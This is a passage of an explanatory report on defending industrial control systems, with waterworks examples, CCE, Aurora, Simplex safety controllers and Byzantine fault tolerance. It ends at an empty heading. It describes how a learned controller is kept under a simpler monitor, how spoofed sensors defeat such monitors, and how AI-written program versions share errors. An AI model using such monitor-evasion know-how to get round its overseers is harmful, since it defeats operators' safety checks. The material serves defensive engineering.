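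Ranking tells an owner what to fix first but not when to stop. Gordon and Loeb proposed a well-known answer in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Let v be the chance of a successful attack this year if the owner spends nothing more, L the loss it would cause, and S(z) the chance that remains after spending z. The owner should choose the z that makes this as large as possible:

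- (v − S(z)) × L − z

Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of S, the best z is never more than 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss vL, and is often much lower.

The reason is diminishing returns. Let s = S(z)/v be the share of the risk that remains, and suppose that each extra dollar removes at most as large a fraction of the remaining risk as the dollar before it. At the best z, the last dollar saves exactly one dollar. If it removes a fraction r of the remaining risk, then:

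- r × s × vL = 1

All the earlier dollars removed at least the fraction r each, so r × z can't be more than −ln s. Multiplying z by the left side of the equation, which equals 1, gives:

- z = (r × z) × s × vL ≤ (−s × ln s) × vL

The quantity −s × ln s reaches its maximum of 1/e when s is 1/e. Baryshnikov proved the rule under this condition in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule* (2012).

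The 37 percent rule can fail when its condition isn't met. Gordon and Loeb had wondered whether 37 percent might be a universal limit, but Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a case that met their original assumptions but where the best amount to spend was up to 50 percent of the expected loss. The best amount can be higher still for all-or-nothing protections, which include many of the best ones in a plant. If a float switch costs $900 and removes an expected overflow loss of $1,000, it is worth buying at 90 percent of the loss, because spending less would buy no protection.

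The model also needs a value for v. When an attacker chooses the time and target, v is mostly a guess, so an owner should try several values before relying on the model's result.

A bigger problem for public services is deciding whose losses to count in L. Suppose a waterworks has a 2 percent chance per year of an attack that would cost it $500,000 in repairs, tests and lost income. Its expected loss is $10,000 a year, so the rule limits its spending to about $3,700. Improvements that cost $8,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.5 percent would save the waterworks only $7,500 a year, so a manager who considers only its accounts would reject them. But if the same attack would cost the whole town $5 million, including the costs of illness and closed businesses, the improvements would save $75,000 a year, more than nine times what they cost.

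In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (2015), Gordon, Loeb and colleagues later added such outside losses to the model. They found that counting these losses can raise the best amount to spend by up to 37 percent of the expected outside loss. In the example, that is up to about $33,000 a year that the works has no financial reason to spend.

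Someone else then has to require the spending or pay for it, and both are difficult in the United States. In the opinion article *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) write that some 45,000 water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, many of which are outside the Environmental Protection Agency's authority and lack the money and staff for good security. The agency tried to extend its rules to cybersecurity in 2023 but gave up after legal challenges and opposition from the water industry. A Senate bill introduced after the summer 2026 attacks would set security standards and provide $600 million a year. Shared equally among the roughly 50,000 systems in the article, that would be about $12,000 each per year, enough for the improvements in the example.

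## Limiting the harm a compromised system can do

Even a waterworks that ranks its repairs carefully will leave some flaws open until the next shutdown and will not have found others. Its owner should therefore also plan for an attacker who already controls the network, and work out what harm the equipment would still allow.

### Starting from the worst outcome

In 2016 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, proposed a method for limiting this harm called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE). It is based on the view that a capable attacker who targets an organisation will get in. Oberhaus (2025) writes in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* that the laboratory's researchers had spent years closing vulnerabilities in the energy sector and had concluded that nobody could patch them all.

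*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) and its companion guides tell the team to assume that the attacker has physical and network access, every password, the right equipment and a good understanding of the process. The work has four phases.

In phase 1, the team lists events that would stop the organisation from doing its job, keeps those that an attacker could cause through a computer, and ranks them. The team scores each event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on each of six criteria, which it also weights. Freeman and colleagues illustrate this with an accident at a power plant. The control system lost power, neither the auxiliary nor the emergency oil pump started, and a steam turbine lost all its lubricating oil while it was still turning. Repairs cost $12 million, and lost income came to $30 million.

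| Criterion | Weight | Points | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Length of outage | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Number of systems hit | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Confidence in the restored system | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 70) | | | 38, or 54% |

Adding up points can hide the worst outcomes. With these weights, an attack whose only effect was to kill several people would score 10, while a long outage with no other effect would score 15. Organisations can choose their own weights, but the waterworks would do better to put any event that could kill someone, here a chlorine overdose, at the top of its list, whatever the score.

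In phase 2, the team works backwards from the equipment that would have to operate incorrectly and maps everything it depends on. The chlorine dose depends on the dosing pump, the PLC, the flow meter, the supplier's modem and the technician who fills the tank. The finished map is just what an attacker would want, so before collecting any information, the team has to decide who may see the map.

In phase 3, the team plans the attack, working out how an attacker would reach each device, what the attacker would do there and in what order, and what would trigger the attack. There are usually many routes, but they meet at a few choke points. For example, every networked route to an overdose ends at the dosing pump. In a project with a large gas company, the laboratory's team studied thousands of miles of pipeline to learn how an attacker could cut off gas to power plants. Oberhaus reports that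 the team narrowed the problem to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices.

In phase 4, the team looks for protections, which make the event impossible to cause through a computer. If there are none, it turns to mitigations, which help staff detect, respond to or recover from an attack. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a tank with a float switch that physically disconnects the pump from its power supply, the same protection as at the water works.

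### Starting from unsafe commands

In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) proposed a different method, STPA-Sec, which extends the hazard analysis method STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to security. A team using it agrees on the losses it wants to prevent, diagrams who or what controls each part of the process, and asks when each command would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways.

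| Problem | Example at the water works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | Nothing stops the pump when the tower is full | The tower overflows |
| A command comes in the wrong situation | The doser starts while the well pump is off | Concentrated chlorine collects in the pipe |
| A command comes at the wrong time | The pump starts only after the tower is empty | The taps run dry |
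| An action lasts too long or ends too soon | A strong dose for cleaning the pipes continues after the cleaning | People drink heavily chlorinated water |

None of the problems in the table requires a broken part or an attacker. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components that haven't failed. A typing mistake could cause any of the problems listed here.

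STPA-Sec covers every command, so it can reveal a danger that nobody thought to list as an event. CCE is better at showing how a deliberate attacker would cause harm and which harm to deal with first. A small waterworks could fill in a table like this one in an afternoon and rank the results by consequence. The second row of this table points to a cheap repair that a list of past disasters might not suggest.

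### Limits that don't depend on software

The most reliable limits are in equipment that runs no software. A relief valve, for instance, has a spring that holds it shut until the pressure in a vessel gets too high. An attacker on the network can't change the spring, but may be able to produce more pressure than the valve can relieve. Engineers often size a relief valve for one fault at a time, but an attacker can open every inlet and close every outlet at once, so engineers should check the valve's size against the worst combination of commands.

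A mechanical overspeed trip protects a turbine in a similar way. At a set speed, a spring-loaded bolt in the shaft flies outwards and releases a catch, which shuts off the steam. Many newer turbines have electronic trips, which are easier to test but may accept new settings from a laptop.

The size of the chemical tank also limits how much an attacker can add. Suppose the water works uses a solution with 120 grams of chlorine per litre and normally adds one gram to each cubic metre of water, which takes about 11 litres of solution a day. If the doser draws from a 1,000-litre tank, an attacker with enough time could add 120 kilograms of chlorine, which is 240 times the usual dose in a full tower. A 20-litre tank that a technician refills by hand limits the attacker to 2.4 kilograms, which is about 5 times the usual dose in a full tower, or 12 times in one that is 40 percent full. The technician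 has to refill the small tank almost every day, and the limit disappears if someone installs an automatic pump to do it.

The next safeguard is a hard-wired interlock, which uses switches and relays instead of a program. An electrician could wire the doser's power supply through the well pump's motor starter, so that the doser has no power while the pump is off. A person has to be in the building to bypass an interlock, so an attacker can't do it over the network.

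A one-way link also blocks incoming commands without relying on software, but it does not stop an intruder who is already inside. In 2016 the laboratory doubted that any such separation would last, because capable attackers can recruit insiders or tamper with equipment before delivery.

Triton showed that attackers can add code to a separate safety system. The separation still helps, because the attacker has to break into a second system.

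Narrow permissions depend on software more than the other safeguards do. They limit what each person or program may do, for example by letting the chlorine supplier's login read the tank level but not change the feed rate. They restrict an intruder who has only one password, as many do, but not one who has every password. For AI systems, Thapa and colleagues recommend an intermediary that controls the model's access to other software.

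### The Aurora generator test

In the Aurora test of March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator by repeatedly opening and closing a circuit breaker. The generator was rated at 3.8 megavolt-amperes, according to GE Digital Energy's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015).

A generator connected to a grid turns in step with it. When the breaker opens, the engine keeps driving the generator against less load, so the generator speeds up and its voltage moves ahead of the grid's in phase. If the breaker then closes, the grid pulls the generator back into step almost at once, and the sudden torque strains the shaft.

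EPRI's *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011) gives the example of an 800 MVA generator that is supplying 400 megawatts when it loses its whole load. Its frequency rises by 3 hertz every second, so after t seconds its voltage leads the grid's by an extra angle of:

- 360 × ½ × 3 × t² = 540 × t² degrees

After a quarter of a second, the phase difference is 34 degrees, more than twice the 15 degrees that engineers typically allow when connecting a generator. Lighter generators drift faster.

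Ordinary generator protection takes about a quarter of a second to act (15 cycles on a 60-hertz grid), according to *Myth or Reality* (Zeller, 2010). Engineers build in this delay so that a brief disturbance doesn't disconnect a healthy generator. Many generators also have a synchronism check, which prevents the breaker from closing when its two sides are out of step. But an attacker can use a breaker further away. The generator then stays in step with the equipment around it, so its synchronism check measures no difference.

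Zeller recommends a synchronism check on every breaker that could connect the generator to the main grid. The check can recognise the problem and block the breaker within 3 cycles. He also recommends a short delay before any breaker closes again, which gives the generator's own protection time to act. Another option is to supervise the main relay with a second one that has a different password and no outside connections. This follows the same principle as the float switch, because an attacker who controls the main relay still can't close the breaker over the network.

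Accounts differ on whether the generator in the test had a working synchronism check. GE Digital Energy writes that it did not, because the test assumed that attackers had disabled the check. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* says that the engineers disabled no such equipment, and that only new hardware can close the gap. The article comes from people who worked for or supported utilities that were trying out that hardware, while GE and Zeller's employer sell relays. Either way, the test is strong evidence that breaker commands can destroy a generator. How easily an outsider could send those commands depends on the site.

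NERC (2010), which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, first warned the industry in June 2007. In October 2010 it issued recommendations and required companies to report their progress every six months, but didn't require them to install anything. Three years later, Power Magazine knew of only two utilities with a programme to install the new hardware.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

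Some processes need a controller that is too complex to verify, such as one with a learned component. The Simplex design pairs it with a simpler safety controller and a decision module, both of which engineers verify. The module monitors the process and switches to the safety controller when the process nears a dangerous state. Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. More recently they have used it with learned controllers, but they have to design the switching rule for each system (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025).

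*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) defines the safe region in two steps. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the safety controller, taking over from that state, can keep every later state admissible. A car heading for a wall 10 metres away at 100 kilometres an hour is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one, because it can't brake in time.

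Suppose a learned controller at the water works runs the pump when electricity is cheap. The safety controller starts the pump when the water in the tower is low and stops it when the water is high. The tower must neither run dry nor hold more than 500 cubic metres. Assume that the gauge is accurate, its readings arrive every 10 minutes, and a fire can raise the town's water use to 60 litres a second for up to two hours.

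With the pump delivering 35 litres a second, the tower loses 25 litres a second during the fire, or 180 cubic metres in two hours. The recoverable states therefore range from 180 to 500 cubic metres.

The decision module has to switch before the level reaches the edge of this region, because the next message may be 10 minutes away. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the margin, based on the fastest possible change and the time between checks:

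- Lower switching point: 180 + (0.060 × 600) = 216 cubic metres
- Upper switching point: 500 − (0.035 × 600) = 479 cubic metres

The learned controller can run the pump in any way between these two levels. Even if an attacker tricks it into giving the worst possible commands, the safety controller takes over in time.

An aircraft has many more quantities to track, such as speed, height and angle. Engineers can put them in a list x and use a model of the aircraft to calculate a table of numbers P. The recoverable region is the inside of an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, where xᵀPx < 1. Abdi and colleagues mention a Simplex system for an F-16 fighter's automated landing manoeuvres.

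The guarantee fails if the sensor readings are false. If the gauge keeps reading 300 cubic metres while the tower drains, the decision module leaves the learned controller in charge. Switching to the safety controller wouldn't help either if it uses the same gauge. Abdi and colleagues assume accurate sensor readings, and Bulusu warns that monitoring a controller's software doesn't prevent someone from spoofing its sensors. The decision module and the safety controller therefore need a level sensor of their own, preferably one that works on a different principle.

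The safety controller and the decision module also need protection from the computer that runs the complex controller. If all three share one computer, a crash in its operating system can stop the safety controller too. *S3A* (2012), which adapts Simplex to protect against malware, puts the safety controller and the decision module on a separate chip. Abdi and colleagues keep everything on one processor but restart it after a fault and reload the software from memory that the running system can't alter. They designed this for accidental faults, but a restart would also remove malware from working memory. The attacker could still return through the same flaw.

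### What a physical layer is worth

Safety engineers often estimate the risk of an accident by layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often something starts to go wrong and multiply that by the chance that each layer of protection fails. Suppose the pressure in a chemical vessel starts to rise dangerously 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in 10, the safety system fails one time in 100, and the relief valve fails one time in 100:

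- 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ accidents a year

That is one accident in a million years, as long as the layers fail independently. But the alarm and the safety system are both on the network. Suppose that 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years, an attacker raises the pressure and defeats both of them. Only the relief valve is left:

- 0.05 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year

This is one accident in 2,000 years, 500 times the original rate. All these figures are invented, but they show which improvements matter.

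| Change | Accidents a year, including attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 5.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Safety system fails a tenth as often | 5.001 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Attacks succeed a tenth as often | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Relief valve fails a tenth as often | 5.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| No relief valve | 5.01 × 10⁻² |

Buying a more reliable safety system makes almost no difference, because the attacker defeats it. Without the relief valve, there would be an accident about every 20 years, and the rate would be nearly the same if the valve were too small for the pressure an attacker could produce.

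*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) adds attacks to layer of protection analysis. The weak point is the data link that often connects the control system to the safety system, because an attacker can use it to get from one to the other. In a test system at Qatar University, a direct attack on the control system had an estimated 3.3 percent chance of success. An attacker who had already taken over the safety system had an estimated 28 percent chance of reaching the control system over the link.

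Tantawy and colleagues also found that above a certain probability of attack, no safety system can meet the plant's target, however reliable its hardware is. In the example, the plant cannot meet a target of 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, because attacks alone cause 50 times as many.

The method is weakened by its data, because, as Tantawy and colleagues acknowledge, there are no agreed figures for the chance that an attack succeeds. They based theirs on their own penetration tests and a public database of flaws. In the example, attacks would have to succeed less than once in 10,000 years to matter less than accidents, and no plant has evidence for a rate that low. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing protections than for predicting an accident rate.

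### Cost and lost efficiency

One objection to physical protection is its cost. ATC (2011), which runs transmission lines in the American Midwest, put the average price of an Aurora protection device at about $10,000 including installation. Power Magazine estimates that a small utility with 20 substations would need 10 to 80 devices, and a large one with 12,000 substations would need 1,000 to 24,000. At ATC's price, the small utility would pay $100,000 to $800,000 and the large one $10 million to $240 million. But ATC notes that accidentally closing breakers out of step has been breaking motors and generators for years, so the devices can be worth having even if nobody attacks.

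The analysis also takes time and money. Peterson (2021), who writes about industrial security, likes much of CCE but was disappointed that it doesn't focus mainly on reducing consequences, since its promoters had argued that skilled attackers would get in whatever the owner did. The criticism is fair for simple plants. A float switch prevents an overflow whichever networked route an attacker takes, so the owner of a waterworks gains little from mapping those routes first and can go almost directly from phase 1 to phase 4. Phases 2 and 3 are more useful at a large site, or where no simple device prevents the harm.

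Protection can also make a plant less efficient. In the Simplex example, the learned controller can use only 263 of the tower's 500 cubic metres. On an ordinary afternoon, that is enough to keep the pump off for about five hours while electricity is expensive, compared with nine hours if it could use the whole tower. Most of the difference is water that the town needs in case of fire anyway. Sending a level message every minute would allow smaller margins and recover about 51 cubic metres, or nearly an hour. Better mathematics can also help. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes the original ellipsoid regions as conservative and cites a method that greatly enlarges the usable region by calculating which states the system can actually reach.

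Sometimes the only complete protection is to give up a useful function. Freeman and colleagues describe a hypothetical worm that spreads from one smart electricity meter to the next and uses their remote switches to cut off customers. The worm can't cut off a customer whose meter has no remote switch, but the utility then has to send someone to disconnect that customer.

### Harms with no physical stop

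Physical limits are good at preventing too much of something, such as pressure, speed or chlorine, but much less useful against too little. A float switch that shuts off a pump, for example, doesn't help if an intruder keeps the pump off. A chemical plant can usually become safer by shutting down, but shutting down a waterworks or a power grid may be what the attacker wants.

Attackers can also exploit protections. If a relief valve releases toxic gas into the open air, an attacker might raise the pressure to force it open. Engineers can pipe the gas to a tank or a flare that burns it, as long as that equipment works without the control network. Freeman and colleagues advise reviewing every proposed change for new risks of this kind.

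They also accept that no safeguard exists for some events. For these, the owner can try to make an attack harder, notice it sooner or make recovery cheaper. Storage helps by delaying the harm. A second tower of the same size would double the time the water works can supply the town after an attacker stops the pump, though it would cost far more than a float switch.

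## Checking whether backups fail together

A second tower provides redundancy, meaning more than one device can do the same job. Plants also install spare pumps, second controllers and extra communication links. A spare helps only if it still works after the main device has failed, so the owner needs to know what could stop both.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

A PLC and a backup controller that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together only once in a million, as long as nothing affects both. But some causes do, such as a lightning strike or a wrong setting that a technician enters twice. Reliability engineers use β for the share of failures that have a common cause. If p is each controller's failure probability, then roughly:

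- P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at 5 percent, the shared causes alone give 5 joint failures in 100,000 demands. Coincidence adds only about 0.1.

| Arrangement | Chance that every controller fails on one demand |
|---|---|
| Two controllers, independent | 0.1 in 100,000 |
| Two controllers, 5% of failures shared | 5.1 in 100,000 |
| Three controllers, 5% of failures shared by all | 5.0 in 100,000 |
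| Two controllers, 1% of failures shared | 1.1 in 100,000 |

A third controller barely helps, because the common cause stops it too. Money spent on removing common causes does far more good.

A shared password is also a common cause of failure. If there is a 2 percent chance that someone steals it this year, the waterworks has the same chance of losing both controllers to a thief, however reliable the hardware is.

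Testing can't easily confirm a low joint failure rate either. By the rule of three, showing that two controllers fail together less than once in a million demands takes 3 million demands without a joint failure, or almost six years of testing at one demand a minute. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for the strictest reliability targets, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

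### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A second copy of a program has the same bugs as the first, so it doesn't protect against them. N-version programming tries to solve this by having separate teams write the program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If there are only two versions and they disagree, there is no majority, so the system has to do something safe, such as turning the signals red, as one Swedish railway system did.

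Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the best-known test of this idea, from 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

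Individually, the versions rarely failed. Six never did, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Programmers who worked separately still made the same mistakes. Every shared fault the researchers had analysed involved versions from both universities. Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

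### The dispute over diversity

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students blamed the result on a casual development process and inadequate testing. They cited their own UCLA study, in which six versions had 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of those faults was identical.

Around 1990, Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because voting compares outputs and two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

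The reply is one side's account, but it cites a NASA study that is hard to dismiss as careless. Four universities produced 20 versions using a method close to UCLA's, and the researchers, including one of the critics, again rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

Diversity can still help. In the 1986 experiment, a single version failed on average 7 times in 10,000, while a vote among three versions failed 0.4 times in 10,000. Voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 17, but would have reduced it by a factor of more than 600 if the versions had failed independently. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this program, and that anyone who relies on several versions should allow for shared errors.

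Researchers have repeated the experiment now that AI makes extra versions easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 working versions in three programming languages. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three.

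That average combines two very different outcomes. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68 percent never failed, while the rest failed about 416 times each on average and never more than 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that only one version made, including those of a version that had failed more than 10,000 times, but it couldn't correct a mistake that two of the three shared. The most common shared mistake was to calculate the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

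Using different AI models helps more than asking one model several times. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Voting among five versions gave 44 percent of the improvement that would have been possible if the versions had failed independently, but only 24 percent when all five came from the same model. The best pair of models was no more reliable than the strongest model alone. The study left out the largest models of its time, so newer ones may do better or worse.

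### Why one liar takes four participants

An attacker who controls one of several controllers can also send different messages to different neighbours. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes an army whose generals have to agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that a system generally needs four computers to tolerate one faulty one, and 3f + 1 to tolerate f faulty ones. Engineers had generally assumed that three were enough to tolerate one.

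To see why three devices are too few, suppose the tower's RTU sends "full" or "low" to controllers A and B, and each controller then sends the other the value it received. Honest controllers have to reach the same decision, and if the RTU is honest, that decision has to match the value it sent.

1. A hears "full" from the RTU, but B reports hearing "low". Either B is lying or the RTU told them different things, and A can't tell which.
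2. If B is lying, A has to follow the honest RTU. A must therefore choose "full" whenever it receives these two messages.
3. By the same reasoning, B must choose "low" when the RTU tells it "low", whatever A reports.
4. If the RTU is the liar, A now chooses "full" and B chooses "low". Two honest controllers have reached opposite decisions.

A third controller, C, solves the problem. Each controller now compares the value it received from the RTU with the two values that the other controllers report, and uses the majority value.

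| Liar | What happens | Values at each honest controller | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | The RTU tells everyone "full", but C reports "low" | Full, full, low | A and B choose "full" |
| RTU | It tells A and B "full" and C "low" | Full, full, low | A, B and C choose "full" |

The controllers can still agree on a false value. If the tower is actually low in the second row, all three controllers agree on the RTU's false reading. A plant therefore also needs several independent sensors, and secure estimation has its own limit on how many of them can give false readings.

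Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, give a shorter argument for the general rule. With n participants, f of them may never answer, so the system has to act on n − f answers. But the silent ones may be honest and merely slow, in which case f of the answers received are lies. The honest answers have to outnumber the lies:

- (n − f) − f > f, so n > 3f

With four participants and one liar, the system acts on three answers, of which at least two are honest.

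Digital signatures reduce the number to 2f + 1 if messages arrive on time, because B can no longer invent a message from the RTU. Castro and Liskov's system uses signatures but still needs 3f + 1, because it has to work even when an attacker delays messages. Their test file service was only 3 percent slower than an ordinary one with no copies, not counting the cost of the extra computers.

All these formulas assume that the attacker controls no more than f participants. If four controllers run identical software, an attacker can use the same flaw to take over all four. Castro and Liskov therefore recommend that each computer have a different implementation, operating system, administrator, and password for full control.

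Few owners go that far. *PatchyBFT* (Vogel, Berger and Kapitza, 2026) reports that most current systems of this kind run one implementation on every computer. Vogel and colleagues used AI models to rewrite up to 65 percent of the code in such programs. In one trial, a model also removed an unpublished bug that it hadn't been told about, which let one computer impersonate another. They leave open whether different models make independent mistakes, and the unchanged code is still a shared weakness. Groups of AI agents that vote on a decision have the same problem. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) points out that different identities, providers or prompts don't prove that such agents fail independently.

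### One supplier, many failures

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for its monitoring software, which runs deep inside Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The crashes were accidental. The update referred to a 21st value where the software supplied only 20, so the software read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows.

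Some customers had set their computers to stay on an older version of CrowdStrike's software, but this didn't protect them because the setting didn't apply to this kind of update. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the computers by hand. A control room whose main and standby servers both ran the software could have lost both within minutes.

Attackers exploited the same kind of dependence when they disrupted refrigeration at French supermarkets one night in October 2026. The finance minister said about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets were affected, according to ABC News' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets* (2026). The stores belonged to competing chains but used refrigeration controls from the same Danish manufacturer, Danfoss. Xinhua's *France : plusieurs centaines de supermarchés touchés par une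 cyberattaque* (2026) reported that the attackers set the units' target temperature to 50 °C. France's cybersecurity agency found a flaw in Danfoss software.

Shops normally back each other up. If a store's refrigeration fails by chance on one night in 1,000, it fails at about ten of the 10,000 stores on an average night, and their customers can shop elsewhere. Seven hundred failures in one night would almost never happen by chance. The minister said France's food supply was not at risk, which is plausible because 93 percent of supermarkets were unaffected.

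A store's own thermometer may not be an independent check. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, cites earlier research showing that flaws in a Danfoss controller could let an attacker switch off the cooling while the controller still reported normal temperatures to staff. It is not known whether the supermarket attackers used those flaws. A cheap thermometer not connected to the controller would reveal the warming either way.

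Installing updates immediately and not installing them at all both carry risks. CrowdStrike's customers suffered because they received a faulty update immediately, while Danfoss said that most of the affected refrigeration systems were old products that no longer received updates. A plant with two controllers can update one, watch it for a few days and then update the other. A faulty update then stops only one controller, although the other keeps its known flaws a little longer.

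### Whether more redundancy makes a plant safer

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts interact in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, meaning one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene. Small failures eventually combine, and extra safety devices can make this worse by adding more parts. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

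Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, disagreed. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which had few serious accidents despite being complex and tightly coupled. The researchers credited constant training, attention to small anomalies, and a willingness to let the person with the most knowledge decide. They also credited redundancy, including people who check each other's work. Their explanation became known as high-reliability theory.

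The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He studied the US nuclear weapons programme, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, and found a series of close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better. In a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, he gave three reasons why adding backups or guards can make a site less safe. They can fail from the same cause, people may leave the checking to each other, and managers who trust the backups may take greater risks.

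Sagan's article on guarding nuclear sites deals directly with attackers. Every additional guard is also another person who might help a thief. If each guard has a 1 in 500 chance of doing so, going from 10 guards to 20 raises the chance that at least one will from 2.0 to 3.9 percent.

Extra devices can have a similar effect. Suppose the waterworks uses computerised level trips that can each cut the pump's power, and each model of trip has an independent 10 percent chance of a flaw that gives an intruder full control of it.

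| Arrangement | Intruder can stop the trips from preventing an overflow | Intruder can use the trips to keep the pump off |
|---|---|---|
| One trip | 10% | 10% |
| Two identical trips, either can stop the pump | 10% | 10% |
| Two different trips, either can stop the pump | 1% | 19% |
| Three different trips, two have to agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Two different trips protect well against an overflow but nearly double the chance that an intruder can use them to cut off the town's water. Before adding a backup, the designer has to decide which of these harms is worse. Requiring two out of three trips to agree reduces both risks, as long as simple wiring, not a computer, counts the votes.

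Perrow and the Berkeley group wrote mainly about accidents, but their theories also suggest what attackers will do. Perrow's theory suggests that attackers will find unplanned connections and that tight coupling will let a small change do great damage. The route from a Polish wind farm to a heating plant's turbine fits the prediction about connections. His theory favours simpler systems with more slack, such as a water tower that holds eight hours' supply. It is hard to test, though, because it doesn't predict when an accident will happen, so even decades without one don't count against it.

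High-reliability theory predicts that alert staff will notice an intruder early. Staff at the Saudi plant restarted it after the first unexplained shutdown, and staff at the Polish plant blamed a contractor for the stopped turbine. Both responses are examples of the complacency that high-reliability theorists warn against, but they don't show that better-trained staff would have caught the attackers. Training may also help less against attacks than against accidents, because attacks are rare and attackers change their methods.

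If Sagan is right, attackers will use the backups as a way in, or rely on each guard to assume that another is watching. His argument is the most useful of the three to a designer, who can check each proposed backup for these problems before buying it.

### A test for independence

You can test a backup by comparing it, in six respects, with the device it is meant to replace. In this example, the PLC at the water works has two possible backups against an overflow: a computerised level trip and a float switch.

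| What they may share | How to check | PLC and level trip | PLC and float switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Ask both vendors what software is inside, including libraries | Same communications library | The switch has no code |
| Credentials | Try each device's login on the other | Same laptop and password | The switch has no login |
| Supplier | Ask who makes the parts and who sends updates | Different makers, same contractor | Different makers, no updates |
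| Power | Turn off one supply and see what stops | Separate supplies | The switch needs no supply to cut the motor |
| Network | List everything that can send messages to each | Same control network | The switch has no connection |
| Staff | List everyone who can change or bypass each | Same technician | Same technician |

Because the PLC and the level trip share a login, the owner can't multiply their failure rates to estimate the chance that both fail. The owner could remove that weakness in an afternoon by giving each its own credentials. The shared library is harder to fix because only the vendors can replace it.

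The float switch shares only the technician, who could bypass it by mistake or on purpose, so a different person should do the monthly test. Checkers also need to look at what the devices depend on. They should count two passwords in the same spreadsheet, or two network links in the same trench, as one.

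## Running by hand, cutting off and recovering

At many plants the last backup is a person who drives to the site and works the equipment by hand. Recovery from an attack then goes through five steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Isolate the control system, which means cutting it off from outside networks while it keeps running.
3. Run the process by hand wherever the controllers don't work or may be lying.
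4. Restore the controllers from trusted copies.
5. Reconnect.

Attacks on US waterworks in July 2026 put more than 30 Minnesota communities through some or all of these steps in the same week.

### The July 2026 attacks

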